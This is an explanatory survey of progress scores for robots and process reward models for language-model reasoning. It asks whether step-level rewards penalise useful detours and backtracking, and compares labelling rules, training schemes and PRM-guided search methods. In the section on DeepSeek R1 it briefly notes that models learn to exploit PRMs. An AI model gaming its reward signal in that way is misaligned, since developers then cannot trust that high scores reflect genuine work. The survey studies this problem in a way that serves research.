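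An overseer can therefore keep a simple measure and tolerate temporary losses, or adopt a complex measure and tolerate none. Both options require information about future states. In Ahmadi and Parrilo's systems, a fixed rule determines those states. With an agent, they depend on what the agent will do, so the overseer needs to know the agent's plan or predict it.

In Ahmadi and Parrilo's example, the simple measure was easier to find. Finding it meant solving for two unknown numbers, the slope of V and the weight τ, while one of the always-falling measures they found for comparison required ten. Mathematicians have proved that every stable system has a measure that always falls, but Ahmadi and Parrilo call these proofs useless in practice because the proofs assume the system's behavior is already known.

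### Robots that learn from progress scores

Robotics offers a practical test of these ideas, because a robot can work for minutes before it succeeds or fails, and researchers increasingly give it progress scores along the way. An easy way to score progress is by elapsed time. If a successful demonstration lasts 100 seconds, the state after 40 seconds counts as 40% complete. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods based on the order of events in demonstrations often assume that later states are closer to completion.

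Time labels rise by construction, so they never penalise a detour in a successful demonstration. If the demonstrator unfolds a shirt to fold it properly, the label rises throughout. But it rises just as steadily if the shirt slips from the robot's grip, so it can't distinguish useful steps from accidents.

*UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) corrects such labels by comparing demonstrations. For each video frame of a robot flattening and folding a garment, it finds similar frames in other demonstrations and averages the times at which they occurred. If a slip brings back wrinkles that usually appear earlier, the corrected score falls. For 13.4% of frames across 150 demonstrations, the score fell by more than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the next 1.7 seconds or so.

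That percentage is an estimate that can't be checked, because nobody measured the cloth's true progress. Zhao and colleagues also trained a robot with labels that marked the 20% of frames with the largest corrected gains. It succeeded in 142 of 180 trials, compared with 131 for a robot trained without such labels. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Even if it were real, it wouldn't show that the correction was responsible without a comparison against uncorrected time labels.

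The method could in principle credit a planned retreat if most demonstrations included it at the same stage and it looked different from earlier states. It could score a retreat as lost progress if only a few demonstrators made it, or if it returned the cloth to a shape typical of an earlier stage. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that progress is ambiguous when similar-looking states occur at different stages, but they don't test a planned retreat.

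*Rethink Before You Execute* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses uncorrected time labels to decide when a robot should stop and replan. Its monitor learns from demonstrations in which progress always rises, and estimates how much progress the robot's next few actions will make. If the estimate is too low, the robot discards those actions and plans again. This raised the success rate by 13.3 percentage points on difficult real-world tasks. The robot carries out the first few actions of each new plan without a check, so a planned retreat could still happen a few actions at a time.

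Two other systems learn from explicit labels for failure and recovery. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into an ordered list of subtasks and scores progress within each one. In the paper's example, a robot assembling a model aeroplane has completed six of nine subtasks and is inserting a screw. When it drops the screw, it loses its progress on that subtask but keeps the credit for the first six, so its score falls from nearly 7/9 to 6/9. The score rises again once the robot makes another attempt.

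After dropping the screw, the robot mistakenly fetches the drill, holds it over the empty hole, puts it back and returns for the screw. The target score stays at 6/9 throughout, so the robot gets no penalty for fetching the drill and no credit for correcting this mistake by returning it.

The effect on learning depends on how the robot uses the scores. In one experiment, Cao and colleagues trained it to imitate recorded actions, weighting each action by the change in progress over one thirtieth of a second. An action received full weight if progress clearly rose, half if progress changed little, and none if progress fell by more than a small threshold. This use of the measure is myopic because a later gain can't restore an earlier action's weight. In another experiment, the robot learned to predict total future progress, so later gains could make up for an earlier loss. The rewards came from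 changes in progress, but Cao and colleagues applied the discount differently from Ng, Harada and Russell, so the exact guarantee doesn't apply.

Both uses helped. In the first round of imitation learning, progress weights raised success from 42% to 58% on each of two assembly tasks, a difference of two successes in 12 trials. With predictions of future progress, the robot inserted a star-shaped piece in 65% of trials, compared with 50% using the best competing score.

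Cao and colleagues also used the scores as a temporary veto. When a robot assembling a toy tractor got into difficulty, a model generated four possible continuations, each with a predicted video of 1.6 seconds. If progress fell in all four, the robot rejected the batch and generated another. Otherwise, it chose the continuation with the highest final score. The robot completed nine of ten tractors with this system and two of ten without it. The typical failures were dropped wheels and skipped steps, which a progress score should catch. But a retreat that took longer than 1.6 seconds to produce progress would score no better than a mistake. The block is not permanent, because a time limit on this mode eventually returns control to the robot's ordinary policy.

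In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) released 3,156 recordings of robots handling parcels and medicine bottles, 263 of which contain a labelled mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The target progress score falls during each mistake, at a rate set by a formula, and then climbs towards the end of the stage. Their progress model, REMORA, selects a plausible score close to its previous estimate from several possible scores. On the bottle task, where 25 of 120 test recordings included mistakes, its average error was 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 3.5 for an earlier model called SARM. SARM was better at ranking moments by progress.

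Wang and colleagues also point out a flaw in a common test of progress models, which checks whether a model's scores rise over time. A model that correctly lowers its score after a setback does worse on this test, so researchers who rely on it may favour models that fail to detect setbacks.

UR-VC, Grana and REMORA can register a loss of progress and the recovery from it, but none of the three papers reports a test in which the robot has to undo finished work to reach its goal. In the labels for Grana and REMORA, a fall in progress represents a mistake or physical failure. Their results show that progress scores can help robots avoid and recover from accidents, but do not show whether the scores can distinguish an accident from a necessary step backward.

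Grana's list of subtasks is one way to make that distinction. If a robot has to take off a wing to fit a part underneath, the user can list "remove the wing" as a subtask, and completing it will raise the score. Korf's extra goal for the blocks, "C on the table", works in much the same way. But the user has to know about the retreat before writing the list. If the robot discovers halfway through that the wing must come off, it will get no credit for removing the wing because that subtask isn't on the list.

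## Does process supervision teach language models to avoid detours?

Language models that reason in text make detours too. A model may build on a mistake for a few lines before noticing it and going back, or it may drop one approach for another. Models do this more on harder problems. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, counted words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" in a model's solutions. The average was 2.5 per solution on grade-school problems and 12 on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

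Process reward models (PRMs) often mark down solutions that take detours, even when the final answer is right. Better labels can reduce that bias. It is less clear whether training on step scores makes a model backtrack less, because training experiments have mostly measured accuracy.

### How steps get their labels

The most direct way to label steps is to ask people. Lightman and colleagues paid graders to read about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems, producing about 800,000 step labels. The graders knew the right final answer but weren't shown a reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to it. In the main phase, they stopped labelling each solution at its first bad step.

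Stopping at the first mistake kept costs down and made the comparison with outcome supervision simple. A wrong final answer already shows that a solution contains a mistake, so the grader only adds the location of the first one. But it also meant the labels included no examples of a step that repairs an earlier one. That mattered little at the time, because models seldom recovered from their mistakes.

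Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. This method heavily penalizes a solution that makes a mistake, even if it then corrects it. Suppose a solution has ten steps, one of which contains a mistake that the next step corrects. If a PRM gives the mistaken step 0.05 and the other nine 0.95 each, the product is about 0.03. A solution with ten doubtful steps at 0.8 each ranks higher, with a score of about 0.11.

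The method worked well for choosing among finished solutions. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it chose correctly from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, and process supervision again did better.

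Uesato and colleagues had found a year earlier that the two kinds of supervision gave similar final accuracy on grade-school problems, although process supervision led to fewer right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between the two studies to scale, since the two methods also performed similarly in their own data when there were few step labels. They deliberately did not train the model that writes the solutions on the PRM's scores, so their results can't show what habits such training would teach.

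A cheaper way to label a step is to sample continuations of the solution from that point and use them to forecast whether it will succeed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which a step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. With eight continuations, a wrong step from which the model recovers one time in five has an 83% chance of being labeled correct (1 − 0.8⁸).

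Such labels can allow for a detour, but they depend on which model continues the solution. Yang and colleagues had two models label the same 1,000 solutions in this way, and the models agreed on only 79% of the steps, and less often on longer solutions. A PRM trained on these labels can score correct steps too low and wrong steps too high. Xie and colleagues show one giving only 40 points out of 100 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3, and 89 points to a step that treats 481 as a prime number, although 481 is 13 × 37.

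### Solutions that contain a corrected mistake

Yang and colleagues tested how PRMs handle mistakes that the solver later corrects. They assembled two sets of solutions, all with the right final answer. In one set every step was correct, and in the other each solution contained at least one wrong step and its correction. They then used three publicly available PRMs to classify each solution as correct or incorrect.

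| PRM | Accuracy on solutions without mistakes | Accuracy on solutions with corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Math-Shepherd did worst, even though its labels came from sampled continuations, which should be lenient toward mistakes that can be corrected later. This is likely because the models behind its training data rarely corrected themselves, so steps with mistakes almost always led to wrong answers and were scored poorly.

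The Qwen model may have had the smallest drop more because it is lenient than because it is good at recognising corrections. In a separate test on individual steps, this PRM accepted 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it accepted were correct. Math-Shepherd was too strict, accepting just 38% of the correct steps, though 86% of the steps it accepted were correct.

Length could also explain part of the drop. Solutions with corrections tend to be long, and older PRMs learned from short ones. Yang and colleagues name this mismatch as one of the main reasons older PRMs do poorly on reflective reasoning. Whatever the cause of the drop from 0.79 to 0.27, a system that relies on this PRM will throw away most solutions of this kind.

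### When does a mistake stop counting?

Yang and colleagues proposed two labelling rules for the steps that follow an error. Under "error propagation", a step is wrong if it builds on the earlier error without correcting it or starting over. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it fixes the error or introduces a new, error-free approach. They gave these rules to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and human checkers accepted 96% of its judgements.

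Of the PRMs compared, one trained on 1.7 million of the resulting labels judged individual steps best, with an F1 score of 0.83 against 0.77 for the next best. (F1 combines the share of correct steps that the PRM accepts with the share of accepted steps that are correct.) When it chose among 64 solutions, it was right on 81.6% of problems in MATH-500, a standard test, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. It got eight of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME right, the same number as Math-Shepherd.

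Learning about corrections may not explain much of this gain. Yang and colleagues also trained a PRM on labels that stopped at the first error, adding solutions until there were as many labels as in the full set. On MATH-500, this version was just as accurate at choosing among 64 solutions (79.2% for both). On the AIME, the PRM trained on the full labels got two more questions right. The labels after the first error were clearly useful, but on the easier problems they seem to have helped mainly by providing more training data per solution.

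In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model from final answers alone, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. They define any continuation of an erroneous solution as erroneous. This definition suits reasoning without self-correction, and they limit their main analysis to that case. For models that backtrack, they sketch an untested extension that would delete the lines the model has withdrawn and score only the remaining argument, so that a correction would lower the estimated chance of error.

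The training data don't fully fit this definition, because a solution that corrects its own mistake and gets the right answer counts as faultless in training. Jia and colleagues tested similar noise by replacing 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones that they still labelled correct. The PRM's average F1 score for finding the first error fell only from 64.3 to 62.0 out of 100.

Xie and colleagues keep the sampled continuations but use a second model to read them. If a continuation reaches the right answer by explicitly revising the step in question, it no longer counts as evidence that the step is correct. The revised step is then labelled wrong, but the correction can still be labelled right. This change raised the PRM's average F1 score for finding errors from 30.4 to 44.3, and further rounds of relabelling raised it to 57.4. When the final PRM chose the best of eight solutions,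 it was right 75.9% of the time, about as well as taking the most common of the eight answers (75.8%).

This example shows how the methods differ. A shop takes 15% off an $80 coat, and the question is what two coats cost. In the solution below, the third line corrects the first, and the final answer is right.

| Line of the solution | People, up to the first error | Sampled continuations | Xie and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
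|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of 80 is 15 | Wrong | Right, if any continuation recovers | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| So one coat costs $65 | No label | Right, if any continuation recovers | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| No, 15% of 80 is 12, so one coat costs $68 | No label | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Two coats cost $136 | No label | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

### Does penalising mistakes discourage exploration?

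The first line of the coat solution is an error, and removing it would improve the solution. But many abandoned attempts contain no error. For example, a solver may try to factor an equation, find that no whole numbers work, and switch to the quadratic formula. Every line is true, so a PRM that checks only validity should not penalize any of them. A grader who also wants each step to move towards the solution might penalize the attempt to factor.

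Training can in principle penalise mistakes without discouraging exploration, but this is harder in practice because difficult problems call for guesses, and some guesses will be wrong. If training penalises each wrong guess, the model may learn to stop guessing. He, Mu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* that too much weight on process rewards may impair trial and error, reflection and self-correction.

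How strongly training penalizes a mistake depends on how the method adds up the rewards. GRPO, a widely used method, generates several solutions to each problem and compares their rewards. Its version for step rewards credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones, each measured relative to the group's average. If a right line earns 1, a wrong line earns 0 and the average is 0.5, the labels of Yang and colleagues give the four coat lines scores of −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. Adding up from each line to the end gives 0, +0.5, +1 and +0.5. (GRPO also rescales these numbers, which doesn't change their signs.) Training therefore reinforces the correction most strongly and neither reinforces nor discourages the original mistake.

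If every line after the first mistake counts as wrong, the four totals are −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5. Training then discourages the correction along with the mistake, so only any reward for the final answer would encourage the model to fix its errors.

He et al. designed their rewards to protect corrections. When a solution reaches the right answer, a language model looks for the place where the solver noticed an error, traces the error back to the step that caused it, and judges the steps in between. Steps in which the solver reflects on the error always count as correct. Consecutive steps with the same verdict are then merged into one "thought" with a single reward, so repeating good steps doesn't increase the reward.

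These rewards grow with the model's success rate on the problem. If one of eight attempts succeeds, a wrong thought receives an eighth of the maximum penalty, and if all eight succeed, it receives the full penalty. Exploring therefore brings only small penalties while a problem is still hard for the model. When the answer is wrong, the method penalises only the reasoning that ended up in the answer, not the attempts the model abandoned, since one of those may have been promising.

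After training on 1,070 problems, a model with 7 billion parameters improved by 6.67 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, equivalent to two of the exam's 30 questions. Outcome rewards alone did substantially worse, according to He and colleagues. The result is encouraging for process rewards that don't penalize reflection, but the score measures correct answers, not how often the model reconsidered.

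*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach, using the PRM to score only failed solutions. Every step of a solution with the right answer gets full credit, so a corrected mistake isn't penalized. In a failed solution, the PRM finds the first error, and the steps before it get partial credit while the steps after it get none. This method did better than outcome rewards alone and earlier PRM methods, both when the model had one attempt and when it had several.

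Liu and colleagues base their case for saving the start of a failed solution on a sample of 3,000 such solutions. In 88% of them, at least one step came before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. They also had a model attempt each of 30 AIME problems 32 times. On eight of the problems, every attempt failed, but the model found the right answer when it restarted from the correct opening of a failed attempt. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the openings, because the model made 32 new attempts from each one, which could give a problem up to 1,024 extra attempts. The model might have solved some of the eight with extra attempts from scratch.

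The method still penalises some good corrections. If a solver makes a mistake, fixes it, and later fails for an unrelated reason, the correction gets no credit because it comes after the first error.

### Rewarding the change in prospects

The technical name for the score that Setlur and colleagues proposed, the change in the chance of success, is the step's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

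V is the value function for a chosen policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected final result if the solver takes step a in state s and that policy continues from there.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that a learner that maximises the sum of the advantages also finds the best plan for the original task, whichever policy supplies the forecasts. As with reward shaping, any plan's expected total is its expected result minus a constant, here the result the forecasting policy would have achieved from the start.

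The theorem doesn't hold for Q itself, although researchers often use such forecasts as rewards. In the software rewrite, the forecasts might assume that a newcomer will finish the job, with a 0.5 chance of success at the start. Replacing the storage module would then score very low at first, while patching the old one would score fairly well throughout.

| Plan | Forecast after each of three steps | Sum of forecasts | Sum of advantages |
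|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the module | 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.5 |
| Patch the old module | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | +0.1 |

A learner rewarded with the forecasts prefers the patch, because it collects a good forecast three times. A learner rewarded with the advantages chooses the replacement, which is certain to succeed, despite an initial loss of 0.3. The paper constructs a task in which rewarding forecasts lowers the learner's score by at least a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1.

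This result resolves the worry about detours only if the learner adds up rewards over the whole plan and the estimated advantages are accurate wherever a new policy might go. Estimates are probably least reliable on an unusual detour, since few earlier solutions took it.

### What step rewards change in training

If step labels carry a risk of penalising detours, a developer might prefer to reward only the final answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also asks how much this would cost in data. Its method is to find step rewards whose totals best match the observed final results, and then to train on those inferred rewards. The main theorem bounds the error in the predicted result of any policy. Up to a constant, the bound is

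H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C is the coverage, or how many times more often the new policy takes a given step in a given state than the policy that produced the data did. Outcome supervision therefore needs more data than process supervision by a factor that grows at most polynomially with H.

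The theorem assumes that someone collected the data in advance, that the true step rewards are among the candidates, and that C is not too large. The last assumption is a problem for text. In the blocks world, many routes lead to the same position, so old data can cover a new plan piece by piece. When a language model writes a solution, the state includes everything it has written so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line never share a later state. If the old policy picks each of 20 good lines half the time and the new policy always picks them, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million. According to the paper, its measure of coverage offers essentially no advantage over counting whole solutions for language models working token by token.

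Liu and colleagues prove a result that seems to conflict with this. They consider a tree of reasoning steps, H levels deep, in which correct paths are rare. Ignoring logarithmic factors, training on final answers needs at least on the order of 2^H/H samples, while rewarding correct openings needs at most on the order of H. The two theorems are compatible because the first assumes that the data already cover the good solutions, while in the second the learner has to find them. Step rewards should therefore help most on problems that the model can hardly ever solve, where a PRM that undervalues an occasional successful detour should also do the least harm.

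The Chinese company DeepSeek chose outcome rewards for R1, its 2025 reasoning model. According to He and colleagues, the work on R1 exposed four weaknesses of PRMs: reasoning is hard to divide into steps, PRMs generalise poorly, models learn to exploit them, and they make training inefficient. These weaknesses don't include the danger of discouraging backtracking. But outcome rewards do allow backtracking, since they don't penalise a wrong turn if the final answer is right, and the reasoning of models like R1 often includes trial and error and reflection. To find out whether step rewards would have suppressed this, one would have to train the same model with each kind of reward and compare how it reasons.

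In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on grade-school problems. They rewarded its steps, its final answer, or a mixture of the two. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

This reward directly penalizes detours. A reference solution to the coat problem has three calculations, with results of 12, 68 and 136. A model that follows it exactly scores 1. A model that first gets 15 and 65, then corrects itself, writes five calculations, three of which match the reference. It scores 0.6 and also incurs the length penalty. An equally good solution that took another route would also lose points.

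The model trained on step rewards alone got 63.7% of the test problems right, compared with 53.8% for the one trained on final answers alone. Models trained on a mixture of the two rewards did better as the weight on steps increased, from 49.3% with a weight of one tenth to 61.1% with nine tenths. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could account for some of the differences. Even so, a reward that punishes detours did not prevent a large gain on these problems, most of which have reference solutions of two to four steps. The result is weak evidence about the AIME, where models reconsider much more often.

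Palandye and colleagues also examined the reasoning on 45 of the problems. The model trained on step rewards did not become more direct. Its solutions differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, against 3.6 for the model trained on final answers, and it sometimes repeated steps or strayed from the right calculation before returning to it. Only 22% of its solutions were logically sound throughout, against 40% for the other model. In their abstract, the researchers claim the opposite on both directness and soundness.

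Only 64% of this model's steps matched the reference, compared with 77% for the model trained on final answers and 79% before any training. Training should have raised the match rate, since the step reward specifically rewarded matching. Either the small sample is misleading or the training and the evaluation measured different things. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that step rewards make a model wander more and no evidence that they make it wander less.

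## What happens when every partial answer must pass a score?

Process reward models (PRMs) can also guide a language model while it works on a problem. The language model proposes several next steps, the PRM scores them, and a search program continues from those with the highest scores. The program usually drops the rest, so a low score halfway through a solution can eliminate it.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

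Suppose a process reward model approves each step of a good plan with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent. A 20-step plan then passes every check with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 0.99 per step, a 100-step plan passes every check about 37% of the time.

Retries can let many more good plans pass. If the model may rewrite a rejected step once, and the second verdict is independent of the first, only one good step in 400 fails twice, and 95% of the 20-step plans survive. But a PRM that rejects a step because it looks like a setback will probably reject a reworded version too. Suppose it would reject 4% of good steps however the model wrote them, and another 1% by chance. Even with unlimited retries, only 0.96²⁰, or 44%, of the plans would pass.

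If the process reward model (PRM) tends to approve or reject all the steps of a plan together, more plans survive on average than if it judges each step independently. For example, if it rejects every step of one plan in twenty and no step of the other nineteen, a typical step still has a 0.95 chance of approval, and 95% of plans survive. The rejected plans are then all of the kind that the PRM misjudges.

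Retries also help bad steps pass. If a bad step passes 5% of the time, a model that submits 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

The same thing happens when a search program keeps the candidate with the highest score. Suppose one candidate can still lead to the right answer and deserves a score two points above the dead ends, but the PRM adds a random error to each score with a standard deviation of one point. One dead end outscores the good candidate 8% of the time. With three dead ends, at least one outscores it 18% of the time, and with fifteen, 40% of the time.

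*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a general lower bound on this risk and shows that it compounds with each step. Sampling more candidates raises the chance of including a good one, but it also adds dead ends that might score well by luck. A program that keeps four partial solutions fails only when at least four dead ends outscore every good candidate, so the risk is smaller but doesn't disappear.

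### When each method uses the scores

In best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions and the program submits the one with the highest score. A step that looks bad can lower a solution's final score, but it can't stop the model from finishing. Greedy search has the model write several versions of the next step, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. Beam search works the same way but keeps several partial solutions at once.

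Greedy best-first search, the FF planner's fallback, always extends whichever partial solution has the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search has the model finish a solution from each new branch, scores the finished solution, and includes that score in the running average of every step that led there. It mostly explores branches with high averages but sometimes explores ones it has rarely tried.

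*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared these methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and a PRM from the same developer.

| Method | What the scores decide | Accuracy | Text generated, relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Which finished solution to submit | 72.7% | 1 |
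| Greedy search, 6 candidates | Which one step to keep | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Beam search, 4 partial solutions | Which four to keep | 71.8–71.9% | 2.5 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Which branch to explore next | 71.2% | 11 |
| Greedy best-first search | Which partial solution to extend next | 46.0% | 8 |

None of the searches beat best-of-8 on average, even with far more computation. For beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, the difference was not statistically significant. One multiple-choice test set lowered the average for Monte Carlo tree search, which scored 31.7% on it, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Across the other 22 test sets, Monte Carlo tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%.

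Greedy best-first search did worst, even though it never discards a partial solution. It reached a final answer only 52.7% of the time, probably because whenever the score fell along one branch, it could jump to another partial solution with a higher score, so it kept opening new branches instead of finishing any. A version that favoured longer partial solutions did only slightly better, at 48.1%.

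The PRM sometimes failed to recognise good work. At least one of the eight finished solutions was right for 79.8% of the problems, but choosing by score found a right one for only 72.7%. The scores also predicted the correctness of the final answer less well earlier in a solution, with a correlation of about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps before the end. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a solution that is going well can still go wrong in its last ten steps. The correlation was also weaker on kinds of problems that the PRM hadn't trained on, so its scores may be less reliable for unusual detours.

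Cinquin and colleagues suggest that beam search does comparatively well because it can keep low-scoring steps that lead to better ones later. This is plausible, but they don't report whether the winning solutions contained such steps, and beam search's accuracy lead over greedy search was not statistically significant. They also tested only one pair of models, though they expect PRMs with similar weaknesses to give similar results.

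A search can also stall even when every step it keeps is correct. In an example from *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), beam search guided by step scores kept expanding a formula correctly without getting any closer to the key argument. The scores checked whether each step was valid, but the search also needed a forecast of whether the step would lead to a solution. Adding an estimate of the final outcome to the scores solved the problem.

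### Small errors and late scores

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses two toy problems to show how slightly wrong scores can mislead a search that only moves forward. The search picks each next step at random, with a chance proportional to the language model's own probability for that step multiplied by the score of the resulting partial answer. The aim is to produce the full range of good answers in the right proportions.

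In the first problem, the model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, choosing each letter with equal probability. A string is good if it contains no c. With correct scores, the program never picks c and picks a and b equally often. If the scores are 10% too high for every partial string that ends in a, the program picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%.

This hardly matters for one letter, but over 100 letters it makes the string of only b's about 130 times less likely than it should be. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the overall distortion grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it is close to total. In this example, a slight bias against one kind of step nearly eliminates the answers that need many such steps, even though the program never rejects a good string.

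In the second problem, the model writes strings of 0s and 1s, and strings with more 1s are better. With correct scores, the program picks 1 about 73% of the time. If each score arrives one step late, it reflects every digit except the newest, so both options get the same score and the program picks each half the time. The next score reflects that choice, but the program can't go back and change it. A string of 100 digits then has about 50 ones instead of 73.

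Beam search can fail even when the scores are exact, if they predict the reward from the wrong way of continuing. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example, shown here for a string of 20 binary digits. If the first digit is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If the first digit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise.

A model that continues at random gets those ten zeros once in 1,024 attempts, so the exact score for starting with 0 is 1/1,024, compared with 1/512 for starting with 1. By the halfway point, beam search has dropped every string that starts with 0, even if it keeps as many as 512 partial strings, so its reward is 1/512. A program that samples in proportion to the scores starts with 0 a third of the time, and later scores guide it to the zeros, so its average reward is at least 1/3. Starting with 0 was the better choice for anyone able to follow it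 with the ten zeros, much as the half-converted program was worth more to the agent that planned the rewrite than to a newcomer.

### Letting the search go back

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm, VGB, that can delete its last step as well as add a new one. It weights each possible next step as before, by the model's probability times the score of the resulting partial answer. It weights deletion by the score of the current partial answer. It then chooses among these options at random, in proportion to their weights.

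Suppose the current partial answer scores 0.6 and two equally likely next steps would lead to scores of 0.1 and 0.2. The weights are 0.05 and 0.10 for continuing and 0.6 for deleting, so the program deletes its last step 80% of the time. If both next steps led to a score of 0.9, it would delete only 40% of the time. The program is therefore more likely to undo a mistake when a later score reveals it.

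The same rule compensates for scores that are too low. If a good partial answer gets half the score it should, the program moves to it half as often. Once there, the weight on deletion is also half what it should be, so the program is more likely to keep extending the answer. The two effects cancel, and the finished answers come out in the right proportions. The rule can't compensate for a score of zero, which is still a veto because the program never reaches that partial answer.

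The main guarantee assumes that the program can check finished answers exactly and that every intermediate score is within a fixed factor of the true value. Under these conditions, the program produces finished answers in proportions as close as desired to the right ones, and the number of moves grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. A run can stop on an unfinished answer, so the basic version may need many runs, but a small modification keeps the total number of moves growing roughly with the square of the length. By contrast, if the program writes whole answers until one passes the final check, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with length.

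Errors in the intermediate scores therefore slow the method down but don't distort the final answers. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the method to models that fill in text in any order, and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends it to continuous outputs.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for scores that are accurate only on average, without an exact final check. The average must be over good answers. Accuracy over the model's ordinary output isn't enough unless the error is exponentially small, because scores that are nearly perfect on that output could still be useless on the rare good answers.

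In one experiment, a small language model had to complete strings of matching brackets after an opening unlike most of its training data. The table shows the results of 3,000 attempts with each method.

| Method | Correct | Different correct answers | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Forward-only sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
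| Greedy search, 8 candidates | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |

VGB was much more accurate than forward-only sampling but took 23 times as many steps. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Sampling among 32 candidate continuations at a time, without backtracking, took 544 steps, got 69.3% right, and found 132 different correct answers. Greedy search was the most accurate method in the table, but it found only 18 different answers. That is fine for someone who needs one correct string, but always taking the highest score left out most of the good answers that the other methods found.

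Another experiment used a veto that never made a mistake. A language model had to write a one-sentence story of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) without the letter "e". Unaided, it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual remedy is to block every token that contains an "e", which enforces the rule but can produce an opening with no natural continuation. In one story written this way, a character "wants to buy two hamburgars". VGB could back out of such openings, and another language model judged its sentences more coherent over a broad range of settings.

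These tasks are small, and none involves long mathematical reasoning. VGB's strongest guarantee also depends on an exact check of the finished answer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that tree search works best when final answers can be checked reliably, such as numerical answers or code with tests.

### Keeping candidates that differ

Joo and Klabjan leave beam search moving forward but change how it chooses which partial solutions to keep. Their rule adds up the scores of the chosen set and subtracts a penalty that grows with the similarity of its members. In symbols, the program maximises

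sum of scores − B√(sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs).

The similarity is 1 between a solution and itself and close to 0 between very different solutions. B reflects how unreliable the scores are.

Suppose the program can keep two of three partial solutions and B is 0.3. Two are nearly identical and score 0.80 and 0.79, while the third takes a different approach and scores 0.70. The similar pair totals 1.59, and subtracting a penalty of 0.60 leaves 0.99. The first and third total 1.50, and subtracting a penalty of 0.42 leaves 1.08, so the program keeps both approaches. The similar pair gets a larger penalty because a PRM that overrates one solution probably overrates similar ones too. Joo and Klabjan prove that the penalty equals the largest possible total error if errors vary smoothly between similar solutions and stay within a limit set by B.

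They tested two small language models with one PRM on four sets of mathematics problems, using 16 or 64 solutions at a time. Ordinary beam search did worse than best-of-N in 9 of the 16 comparisons. The new rule did better than best-of-N in 11 comparisons and matched it in the other five.

Most of the gains were modest. On the two larger problem sets, the new rule changed the accuracy of ordinary beam search by between −0.2 and +4.4 percentage points. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17–35%, but the accuracies they list imply about 3–28%, depending on the model and the number of solutions. Much of that improvement comes from the AIME competition problems, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% means about two more correct answers out of 30.

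They also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and the new rule lost 1.4%. The new rule thus gave some protection against random errors, but a PRM that consistently marks down setbacks makes a different kind of error. If a detour scores slightly below its rivals, the new rule might keep it because it is unlike them, but if it scores far below them, the program will still drop it.

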